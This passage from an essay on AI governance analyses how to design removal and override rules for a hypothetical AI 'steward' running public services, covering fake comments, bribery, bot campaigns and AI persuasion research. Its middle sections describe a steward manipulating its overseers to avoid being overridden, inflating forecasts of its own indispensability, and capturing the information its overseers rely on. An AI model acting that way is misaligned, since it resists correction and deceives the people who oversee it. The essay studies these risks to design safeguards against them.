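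One commenter objected that trust is a matter of degree, so nobody can say exactly when it is handed over, and suggested asking how much oversight and how many checks remain. Drafters could apply this by having inspectors report, before each renewal, whether staff had managed to switch the steward off without its help and how many of its proposals officials had rejected or changed. A low number might only mean that the proposals were good, but officials who have not disagreed with the steward for ten years should at least ask why.

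### Choosing the interval

A scheduled review can find a fault that has caused no alarm, and it can start without anyone accusing the steward. How much these reviews help depends on how often they happen. Suppose a hidden fault starts on a random day between two reviews, and the steward then has a fixed daily chance of becoming impossible to correct. Suppose also that each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly ending a sound steward's mandate.

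| Time between reviews | Fault still correctable at next review, 1% daily risk | Fault still correctable, 0.1% daily risk | Sound steward removed within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| 90 days | 66% | 96% | 81% |
| 1 year | 27% | 84% | 33% |
| 5 years | 5% | 46% | 8% |

No review interval does well on every measure. Frequent reviews catch more faults in time, but each one is another chance to remove a sound steward by mistake. The drafter can avoid much of this trade-off by separating inspection from renewal. Inspectors could examine the steward every month and start the staged procedure if they found a fault, while the legislature voted on the mandate every few years.

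Even monthly inspections would miss many fast failures. If a fault had a 10 per cent chance each day of becoming uncorrectable, it would still be correctable at the next inspection only about 30 per cent of the time, so people also need a way to act on an alarm. A scheduled date doesn't guarantee calm either. Parliament held its early renewal debates during the bombing campaign.

Staggering the dates by function would make each lapse less disruptive. If the steward's power over hospitals expired one year and its power over the electricity grid the next, legislators could end one without disrupting both. They would also review the steward more often and might, while reviewing one function, find a fault that affected all of them. But functions may depend on one another, and legislators who barely attend one debate a year are unlikely to attend twelve. A few large groups of functions would probably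 work better than many small ones.

### Evidence for renewal, and ties

The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) describes two ways British ministers can get an order through Parliament. Under the negative procedure, the order takes effect unless either House objects, while the affirmative procedure requires both Houses to approve it. A mandate that could be renewed under the negative procedure would be close to permanent, so a drafter who wants each renewal to be a real decision should require approval.

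The rule should also require an independent report several months before the vote. It should cover the results of the drills and present the best case for ending the mandate. The reviewers should be free to conclude that the steward is no longer needed, which Shackleton's terms of reference did not allow. If the operator delays the report, legislators may need a short extension, but the steward should have reduced powers during that time so that the operator gains nothing by stalling.

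The right default for a tie depends on what prompted the vote. If voters are independent and equally accurate, a tie doesn't change the probability of failure. In the earlier example, that probability is 2 per cent at a routine review and 17 per cent after one alarm. If a missed override is 20 times as harmful as a mistaken one, removal is justified once the probability of failure exceeds about 5 per cent. The steward should therefore stay after a tie at a routine review, but be removed or at least suspended if the tie follows an alarm.

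A missed vote needs a different default, because it may be an accident like the one in 1998. A steward that stopped at midnight because of a drafting error could leave hospitals without electricity, and one that carried on would be acting without authority, as London's police did 86 times. The operator should have to give public notice well before any power expires. A missed vote should trigger a single extension of a few weeks, during which the steward could keep existing services running but not take on new work.

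## Guarding against manufactured alarm and blocking minorities

Anyone who knows the override rule can plan around it. A company that wants the steward's contracts might pay to keep people afraid of a sound steward until the delay ends and the vote passes. A company that supplies the steward's computers would lose business if people removed a failing steward, so it could try to hold enough votes to block the override, dispute the evidence or stall until time runs out. Either company may sincerely believe what it says, so both strategies can look like ordinary politics.

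### Fake public comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that an industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted another 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace 1.6 million more on the same side.

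According to Law & Crime, the industry's contractors offered people rewards such as discounted children's films for their personal details, and put real people's names on comments without their consent, including the name of someone who had been dead for seven years. The campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Volume alone did not decide the matter, since there were slightly more fake comments on the other side and the FCC still repealed the rules. But a minister who already wanted to remove a steward could use fake public support as cover in the same way.

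At 49 cents each, 100,000 messages a day would cost about $340,000 over a one-week delay and $1.5 million over 30 days. That is very little for a company hoping to win a national health system's contracts, so it could still afford the messages if the delay were longer.

A smaller body may be easier to influence. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that opponents had sent the agency more than 20,000 emails through a platform advertised as AI-powered. Staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

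Three out of five is consistent with a true share of about 15 to 95 per cent, so it is weak evidence about the other emails. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, so the board might have voted the same way without the emails. With 200 replies from a random sample, the staff could have estimated the share of false messages to within about 7 percentage points. An override rule could require a check of that size before officials cite the number of messages as evidence of public opinion.

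They would have to do it quickly. On 20 July 2026, comments on a proposed US rule about transgender gun buyers overwhelmingly opposed it. Three days later, more than half of all comments supported it. An investigation republished in The Advocate's *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* (2026) found signs of machine generation in 96 per cent of the supportive comments.

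### What AI-run accounts add

Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, point out that investigators caught the FCC campaign because it was crude. Language models can now write a different message for every account. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the replies they get. They worry mainly that such agents create a false impression of independent agreement. In the earlier example, a second independent alarm raised the estimated chance that a steward was failing from 17 to 67 per cent. If one operator ran the accounts behind both alarms, the estimate should have stayed at 17 per cent.

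Groups in China, Iran and Israel have already used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots, according to a New York Times investigation reported by the Jerusalem Post (*NYT*). It is less clear how much such campaigns change people's minds. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion is still in question.

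OpenAI rates the influence campaigns it finds from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. In October 2026 it gave a Russian campaign a 5 and an Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). During protests in Bolivia, the Russian group had released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. A similar recording about a steward and a city's hospitals could start an override, and people who used a chatbot to check it might get the same false story. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites, covering 14 US states, that someone apparently built to shape chatbots' answers.

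Detection works much better on loud campaigns than on quiet ones. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added fake channels run by a language model to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels. Software that looked for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but did no better than chance once each channel reworded its posts. Software that compared meanings, even between Russian and English, still found campaigns in which each channel pushed the story four times a day. When ten channels spread a vague rumour only once a day, a list of the ten most suspicious channels contained at most one of them.

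To catch eight of those ten, the software also had to flag about 17 per cent of the genuine channels, or some 32 out of 195. It wrongly flagged 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small. In a separate simulation, it often mistook channels that had only picked up the campaign's story for members of the campaign.

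Watching accounts for longer makes bots easier to detect. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained a detector that scored about 0.72 on single posts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.97 with 20 posts from each account. The test used older bots that had given themselves away, so newer ones would probably be harder to find. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found that bots could be detected as well from account history alone as from history and text together, even after their posts had been rewritten to look human. However, people could try to evade this check by buying old accounts.

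Even a perfect detector would not show whether an alarm was justified. In August 2026 the social network X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which 200 were posting against AI data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that they amplified posts by real American citizens. Repetition by bots did not weaken those citizens' objections. If officials could dismiss an objection because bots had spread it, a steward's operator could defeat any objection by paying for bots to repeat it.

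### Manufactured doubt

The tobacco industry is the classic example of the opposite strategy. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. Ten years later, the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. An executive at one company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found that some of the scientists who had helped the industry later disputed the evidence on acid rain and global warming.

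The companies only had to show that the safety of cigarettes was still an open question. How well this tactic works against an override depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a steward is failing at 97 per cent, or odds of 32 to 1, and its operator commissions a report that halves those odds. The chance falls to 94 per cent, which is too low for an override if the rule requires 95 per cent. If the rule requires only 5 per cent, the operator would have to cut the original odds by a factor of about 610 to block the override.

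A demand for more research can also be sincere and correct, as it would have been when scientists assured Cumbria's farmers that the caesium would soon be gone. One way to tell a sincere demand from an insincere one is to have both sides agree before the inquiry which tests would settle the question. If an operator then rejects the agreed test after seeing the result, its position is at least clear.

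### The liberum veto

From the mid-seventeenth to the late eighteenth century, any member of the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, the Sejm, could end its session and cancel everything it had passed by calling out "I do not allow it". Historians usually credit the first use to Władysław Siciński, who in 1652 objected to extending a session beyond its time limit. Some have suspected he was acting for a powerful magnate, but there is no evidence of it.

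Roughly a third of the about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to use the veto, and one deputy was enough. If each of 170 deputies had only a 1 per cent chance of accepting a bribe, there was an 82 per cent chance that at least one would.

Poles could get round the veto by forming a confederation, under which the Sejm decided by majority. They abolished the veto in 1791, but within four years Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country. The veto was only one reason for Poland's weakness, but the consensus of major powers in the night-watchman essay would work in much the same way. A power that wanted to keep a failing steward could block its removal without having to bribe anyone.

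### The price of a vote

Under a two-thirds rule, an override in a legislature of 100 needs 67 votes. A group that buys or persuades 34 members leaves at most 66, so it can block the override even if everyone else wants the steward gone. Under simple majority rule, it would need 50 members to block. Raising the threshold by one vote means that a group manufacturing an override must win over one more member, while a blocking group needs one fewer.

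Both groups can count on some votes from the start. Suppose 30 members would vote to remove even a sound steward, and 20 would vote to keep even a failing one.

| Votes required | Members to win over for a manufactured override | Members to win over to block a warranted one |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 21 | 30 |
| 56 | 26 | 25 |
| 60 | 30 | 21 |
| 67 | 37 | 14 |
| 80 | 50 | 1 |

If each member costs $1 million to win over, raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds increases the cost of manufacturing an override from $21 million to $37 million and cuts the cost of blocking one from $30 million to $14 million. A drafter should therefore consider which side is likely to have more to spend. A steward that runs hospitals will have rich contractors with a reason to protect it, which favours a lower threshold. The night watchman's richest opponents might be governments that want to invade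 their neighbours, which favours a higher one.

Extra stages have the same effect as extra votes. Suppose each group has a 50 per cent chance of getting its way in any one vote. If an override must pass two votes, a manufactured one passes 25 per cent of the time, and a blocking group can stop an override 75 per cent of the time. The blocking group may only need to delay the override. At the daily risk of 1 per cent used earlier, three 30-day extensions give a failing steward a 60 per cent chance of becoming impossible to correct.

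The real price could be far lower than the table implies. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows how a group can capture a committee for almost nothing. Suppose each of 100 members would give up the result she wants for $1 million. The group promises each member $1.1 million if she votes its way and her vote decides the result, or $1,000 if she votes its way and it doesn't. She does better by accepting, whatever the others do. So all 100 accept, nobody's vote is decisive, and the group pays $100,000 in total, whichever result it wants and whatever the threshold. This assumes that members care only about the result and their own payment, and that they trust an illegal promise. Many members would not fit these assumptions, but the group needs only enough who do to get its result.

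### Remedies and their side effects

Secret ballots defeat this scheme because the group can't check how anyone voted. They also protect members from a frightened crowd. But they make blocking easier for a legislator who has a private reason to keep a failing steward, since she never has to explain her vote. They also don't hide absences. Gary Cox and J. Morgan Kousser found in a 1981 study that after New York adopted the secret ballot, parties turned to paying their opponents' supporters to stay at home. If the threshold is based on all members, not just those who vote, a group could pay 34 members to stay away and check that they did by counting the empty seats.

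Choosing decision-makers by lot at short notice prevents a group from bribing them in advance. A group that had won over a quarter of the public would get the 34 seats needed to block a decision in a random panel of 100 only about 3 per cent of the time. Small panels are riskier. In a panel of 12, where five votes are enough to block, the same group would succeed 16 per cent of the time. The lottery does much less against manufactured alarm, which reaches the whole public before anyone draws names. Short notice makes that problem worse, because members have less time to find out that a recording is fake.

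Identity checks would have stopped one teenager from posing as 7.7 million people. They would have done less to stop the industry's comments, which used real people's names, unless officials had also contacted those people. Identity checks can also help a blocking group. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules endanger whistleblowers, and an engineer who has seen the steward falsify records may stay silent if she has to identify herself to its operator. A drafter can avoid most of this problem by requiring identity checks for signatures that count towards a total, but not for evidence. Investigators can test a document without knowing who sent it, and they need to answer an argument only once, even if they receive 20,000 copies.

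Disclosure of interests seems useful against both groups. The consultant behind the California emails did not answer questions about who had paid for them, and the board would have had good reason to ask before it voted. Members should also disclose any income from the steward's operator or its competitors. The main danger is that people will treat a disclosed interest as proof that a claim is false. A competitor may be the only organisation with the skill to find a real fault and a reason to look for one, so dismissing its warning would help those who want to block the override.

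Penalties for false alarms are the remedy most likely to backfire. An engineer who cares as much about avoiding the penalty as about being proved right will speak up only if she thinks the steward is more likely than not to be failing. Yet if a missed override is 20 times as harmful as a mistaken one, an override is justified when the chance of failure is only about 5 per cent. For her to speak up at that level, avoiding the penalty could matter to her at most a twentieth as much as being proved right. A drafter should punish forgery, impersonation and hidden payment, but never an honest mistake, and should punish an operator that hides evidence at least as severely.

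Those penalties also have to apply to whoever paid for the campaign. Three of the companies behind the fake FCC comments agreed to pay $4.4 million. The industry group that spent $4.2 million on the campaign paid nothing, because the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew of the fraud.

The last remedy is to let separate bodies, such as a legislature, an inspectorate and a citizens' panel, each trigger an override on their own. Suppose a group has an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing each of the three, and that any body it doesn't capture decides correctly.

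| Bodies that must agree | Manufactured override succeeds | Warranted override blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3% | 66% |
| Any two | 22% | 22% |
| Any one | 66% | 3% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree makes blocking easy, and letting any one act alone makes it easy to manufacture an override. A drafter can set different rules for different remedies, so that any one body could order a short suspension but dissolving the steward would take two. As with separate votes, this works only if the bodies are independent. If a single campaign captured either all three or none, every rule in the table would fail 30 per cent of the time.

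## Limiting the steward's influence on the decision

A steward can sway an override vote without bribing anyone or forging comments, because it may already supply most of what the voters know. If it runs a country's hospitals, it probably collects the figures on deaths and waiting times, writes the ministers' briefings, and forecasts how many patients would die if people removed it. It might also moderate the citizens' assembly that considers the override.

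The steward's forecast of the harm of its own removal could alone determine whether it is overridden. In the earlier example, removal was justified once the chance of failure passed about 5 per cent, and one alarm put that chance at 17 per cent. But if the steward overstates the harm fivefold and nobody can check, the threshold appears to be 20 per cent, and the alarm no longer seems to justify an override. The steward could do this without inventing any figures, by assuming that human planners would take years to relearn their jobs.

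### Why a benevolent steward might manage its overseers

Clark's argument that even a steward devoted to human welfare could gain from making an override less likely has six steps:

1. The steward has a goal that takes time, so it will achieve less if people switch it off or change the goal before it finishes.
2. People can do either at any moment and for any reason.
3. The steward treats its goal as settled. It does not expect an override to teach it anything about the goal, or to catch a mistake it would otherwise make.
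4. To such a steward, a possible override is purely a loss. The expected loss is the chance of an override multiplied by the damage an override would do to the goal.
5. Making an override less likely is therefore worth something to the steward, whatever its goal. It has a reason to act if it can find a method that costs less than it gains.
6. A goal of human welfare rules out harming the population, because that would defeat the goal. It does not rule out becoming indispensable, or influencing the few people who hold the veto.

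The last step depends on how the steward counts welfare. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people, at AI companies and their regulators, hold a veto on behalf of 8.1 billion. If the steward adds up everyone's welfare equally, and manipulation harms only the people it manipulates, then manipulating all 20,000 would reduce total welfare by at most 2.5 millionths. Manipulation that gained a thousandth of the total would do at least 400 times as much good as harm. If 200 members of a community of 10,000 held the veto, the harm could reach 2 per cent of the community's welfare.

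On this reasoning, a referendum gives the steward more reason for restraint than a panel of nine inspectors does, but only if the steward counts manipulation as a harm. A steward that cared only about how happy people felt could manipulate the whole electorate without hurting its goal, as long as everyone stayed happy.

The argument fails for a steward that treats people's informed control as something it must never violate, or that thinks unaccountable government harms everyone who lives under it. The main exception is a steward that values being corrected. Like the robot in the off-switch game, it may expect to learn from people's decisions what they want. Or it may be sure of its goal but expect to make mistakes that people would catch. In either case, if it manipulated its overseers, it would lose their corrections, however few overseers there were. Clark warns that this protection weakens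 as the steward becomes more competent and expects to make fewer mistakes.

Clark conjectures that real stewards would regard their goals as settled by default. But Clark concedes that current evidence is against this, since models that resist oversight in tests seem to do so more because of their training than their capabilities.

The argument also doesn't show how much the steward would gain. Suppose an override would set the steward's goal back by 100 units. Eliminating the chance of an override is then worth 1 unit in a quiet year, when that chance is 1 per cent, and 60 units during an alarm, when it is 60 per cent. The steward therefore has most to gain from influencing people while they are deciding whether to remove it.

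A long period without overrides doesn't show whether any of this has happened. Clark distinguishes trust, where well-informed people see no reason to intervene, from capture, where they don't intervene because the steward has distorted what they know. The powers go unused in both cases, so people need some information that did not come through the steward to tell the two apart.

### Checks that fail together

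Rost raises a related problem that can arise even if the steward has no motive to interfere. Rost draws a comparison with central banks, which democracies hold to account in three ways: the bank publishes its reasoning, its officials answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its leaders. These checks can work separately. A bank that explains itself badly might still face tough questioning, because legislators have their own economists and can see whether inflation is on target.

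With a superintelligent authority, all three checks depend on whether people can judge its work. If they can't follow its reasoning, publishing that reasoning achieves little, and they can't evaluate the authority's answers or tell when to replace it. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it.

Suppose a legislature, an inspectorate and a citizens' assembly would each miss a steward's failure 20 per cent of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the same analysis from the steward misleads all three, the chance that they all miss the failure rises to 10.7 per cent, about 13 times as high.

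Each filter is weaker when people depend on the steward for information. A delay is useful if new evidence arrives, but if all of it comes from the steward, people spend the delay learning only the steward's side. Under a two-thirds threshold, 67 votes count as 67 separate judgments, even though the legislators may all have read the same briefing. An assembly can question its witnesses for months and still be unable to tell which figures are wrong.

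Rost probably overstates how often this would happen, since people can judge many results, such as a power cut, without understanding how a system produced them. The problem is much worse when the steward slants its advice, because that failure leaves few visible signs. Rost accepts that a system's record can be some guide to its quality, and suggests limiting such an authority to fields where people can assess the outcomes. Another suggestion is to have several AIs with different objectives check one another.

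### How well AI persuades

The steward might also argue its case directly. Existing chatbots are good at this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, assigned 19 models to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations shifted views by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

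Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, but about 30 per cent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 per cent on average.

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to shift. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that conversations with more than 2,300 Americans moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by at least 10 points. An override vote might be more like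 the ballot measure, because most people would have thought much less about the steward's performance than about leading presidential candidates.

Results comparing chatbots with human persuaders have changed quickly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reported an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video lasting up to a minute. In an experiment that began in August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested on immigration was more persuasive than the human alternative.

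Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, but AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. AI remained more persuasive even after debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have said in their place.

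The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with similar amounts of persuasion. A failing steward might therefore defend itself about as convincingly as a sound one.

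Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an override vote would come much sooner. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month, so a one-week delay might remove little of the effect, especially if the steward kept talking.

Some people also act on what a chatbot tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, AI increased donations to a children's charity, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, although donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus.

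These experiments don't show what would happen in an override dispute. The participants were paid to take part and talked to one persuader, with nobody arguing the other side. In the American experiment, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In a real dispute, voters could ignore the steward, and its opponents could use AI too. But the steward would not need to persuade many people to change the result of a close vote. If 60 of 100 legislators favoured an override and 51 votes were needed, it would fail if ten of the 60, or about 17 per cent, changed their minds. In the debating study, 48 per cent of participants who began opposed to a policy supported it after talking to AI. Legislators would presumably be more stubborn, but the steward would need to persuade a much smaller share of them.

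### AI in the moderator's chair

An assembly's organisers might use AI to run its discussions. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how it works. Each member writes an opinion, and the system drafts several statements meant to capture the members' common ground. The members vote for the statement they prefer and criticise it. The system then writes revised versions, and the members vote again.

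According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants preferred these statements to ones by human mediators and rated them as clearer and fairer. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms, and members' views moved closer together. That could help an assembly finish in days instead of months. However, in a survey of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a discussion if AI was helping to run it.

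The main risk is that a moderator can affect the result without anyone noticing. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied 879 people who met in groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but in one experiment they reduced one charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. The facilitators often restated members' proposals, which seems to have given unusual ones more weight.

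Participants preferred the facilitated discussions and trusted the process more. Many said the facilitator made sure everyone was heard, although members' shares of the conversation had not become more equal. The analysis of the charities' shares was exploratory, and the discussions lasted only five minutes, so the size of the effect in a real assembly is uncertain. But a steward moderating a discussion of its own removal would have a stake in the result, which these facilitators did not.

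Newer designs could give AI a larger role. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that mediated discussion still takes participants a lot of time, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. If the steward supplied those representatives, it would be representing both sides. An assembly on an override should use human moderators, or a system that the steward neither built nor runs.

### Users who want their AI back

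A steward may have supporters it never tried to recruit. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. Users protested online, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o had manipulated anyone. Some users preferred its writing, and people are entitled to complain when a company withdraws a product they pay for. But the model had a known tendency to please. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it excessively flattering. An AI trained partly on whether users like its answers can build a following that makes it harder to remove, even if nobody intends this.

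The reversal was temporary, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead, perhaps because most users had by then spent months with newer models. People who depend on a steward might also accept its removal more easily if they had already used the replacement, which is another reason to run drills.

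The case also shows that a ban on lobbying would come too late if it began only when someone proposed an override, because people would already have grown attached to the steward over years of ordinary use. A drafter could forbid the steward to discuss its own future in everyday dealings with the public, and have inspectors test it regularly for flattery.

### Whether to silence the steward

Keeping the steward out of the debate altogether would limit its influence, but it may also deprive voters of their best-informed source. The steward might have the only evidence that a hospital's backup system will fail, or that an incriminating document is a forgery. A steward that found a fault in itself would also need a way to report it. And if the steward had to stay silent while a competitor used AI to campaign for its removal, voters would hear a well-resourced case from only one side.

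Whether the steward's testimony helps depends on how well people can check it. Suppose that, without testimony, a rule allows 80 per cent of warranted overrides and 20 per cent of panicked ones.

| Effect of the steward's testimony | Warranted overrides that pass | Panicked overrides that pass | Separating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testimony | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Sound and failing stewards each talk people out of half | 40% | 10% | 4 |
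| A failing steward stops a quarter, a sound one three-quarters | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| A failing steward stops half, a sound one a quarter | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |

If people can't tell good testimony from bad, hearing the steward halves the number of overrides that pass, warranted and unwarranted alike, and leaves the separating power unchanged. If they can check its claims, hearing it could triple the separating power. If a failing steward argues more effectively because it is willing to mislead people, it is better not to hear the steward. The persuasion experiments suggest that people talking to an AI on their own would struggle to check its claims, so the steward should testify to investigators before it addresses the public.

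One way to check the steward's testimony is to appoint a second AI to argue against it. The second AI could read millions of records and write as fast as the steward, which human critics could not. But if it came from the same developer, it might share the steward's faults, and if it was much less capable, it might lose the argument while being right. A public debate between the two would also give voters more claims than they could assess. The second AI would be more useful to the investigators. It could look for errors and propose tests that people could carry out themselves.

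Independent measurements avoid much of this, because people don't have to decide which AI is more convincing. Hospital staff could count deaths and send the figures to a statistics office whose records the steward can't edit. These counts would expose a steward that was hiding deaths, but they are less useful for judging a forecast. As Rost points out, a very capable authority may change conditions so much that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it. Districts that had recently run their own services would provide the best independent evidence of the harm removal would cause.

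Publishing everything the steward told legislators and assembly members about the override would reveal whether it had made inconsistent promises or sent a frightening forecast only to undecided members. But it would not necessarily make the steward less persuasive. The Americans who talked to chatbots about the election knew the purpose and still changed their views, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their effect.

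The steward could also make one fixed statement and then stay silent. Everyone would see the same text, so critics could check every claim in it. The statement would also be less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The message still had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so a fixed statement could leave the steward with a lot of influence.

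A short statement from the steward, with some room for questions, seems the best starting point. Within a one-week delay, the steward could publish its statement and evidence on the first day. For the next three days, investigators and both sides could send it written questions, which it would answer publicly at limited length. Critics would have the last three days to reply. In debates, limiting the AI's length and speed made it only as persuasive as the best human debaters, rather than more persuasive, but a superintelligence might need far fewer words.

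The silence could not be complete, because the steward would still be running services. It might discover an urgent danger, so it should be able to warn the inspectors, who would decide within hours whether to publish the warning. It could also influence the vote through its work, such as by clearing a hospital waiting list the day before. The inspectors should compare its performance that week with the previous few months and tell voters about any sudden improvement.

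## Checking whether the decision was a considered one

After an override vote, people will argue about whether the voters had thought the decision through. An auditor can ask the voters again, ask for their reasons and study what they said to one another, but can't observe what they would have concluded with perfect information and unlimited time. Researchers developed most of these methods for opinion polls and citizens' assemblies, not for emergencies.

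### Asking people again

The simplest check is to put the same question to the same people a few weeks later. The auditor has to compare each person's two answers, because the totals can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose 70 of 100 members vote for an override, and 70 vote for it again two weeks later. The totals would be about as steady if every member answered at random, with a 70 per cent chance of voting for it each time. But only about 58 members would then give the same answer twice (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), so the repeat vote is evidence of a considered decision only if well over 58 do.

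In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same Americans were asked some policy questions again, their answers matched about as well after four years as after two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match should have become worse with time. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion. Other researchers attribute the inconsistency to the surveys, so an auditor should word the question in several ways before concluding that voters have no real opinion.

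Stability is also easy to misread, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it, and a mistaken fear can last for decades. If inspectors clear the steward between the two votes, the concern is with members who don't reconsider.

### Feeling informed and being informed

The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich tried to identify weak opinions without a second interview. His "mushiness index" rates an opinion from mushy to firm using four questions, which Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion* lists: how much the issue affects people personally, whether they feel they have enough information, how often they discuss it with family and friends, and how firm their position is. Smith (2024) recalls in *The Formula For Scrutinizing Brand Survey Data* that Yankelovich hoped pollsters would publish such a measure with their results, but it never caught on.

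Opinions were less firm when a question asked about opposing something than when it asked about favouring it. A vote to remove a steward could therefore look less settled than a vote to keep it only because of how the question was worded. An auditor could ask half the voters about removing the steward and half about keeping it.

The index also measures only whether people feel informed. As MediaPost points out, their facts needn't be correct, so someone who has read three false reports about the steward may count as having a firm opinion. Yankelovich himself set a much higher standard for considered judgment, but hardly any override could wait for the public to meet it. Writing for CNN Money (1992), he warned that strong feelings don't mean settled views, and said that public opinion on a complex issue takes at least ten years to mature.

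Another method tests people's knowledge instead of relying on their own sense of being informed. According to Bet On It's *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a survey tests people's political knowledge, then asks about their policy views and backgrounds. The analyst estimates how views vary with knowledge among otherwise similar people, and predicts how everyone would have answered if they had scored high on the test. Scott Althaus applied this method to American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that ignorance could make the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

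Suppose 80 per cent of voters know little about the steward, and 75 per cent of them want it removed. The other 20 per cent are well informed, and half of them want it removed. Total support for removal is then 70 per cent. Assuming the two groups are otherwise alike, an estimated 50 per cent of all voters would support removal if they were well informed.

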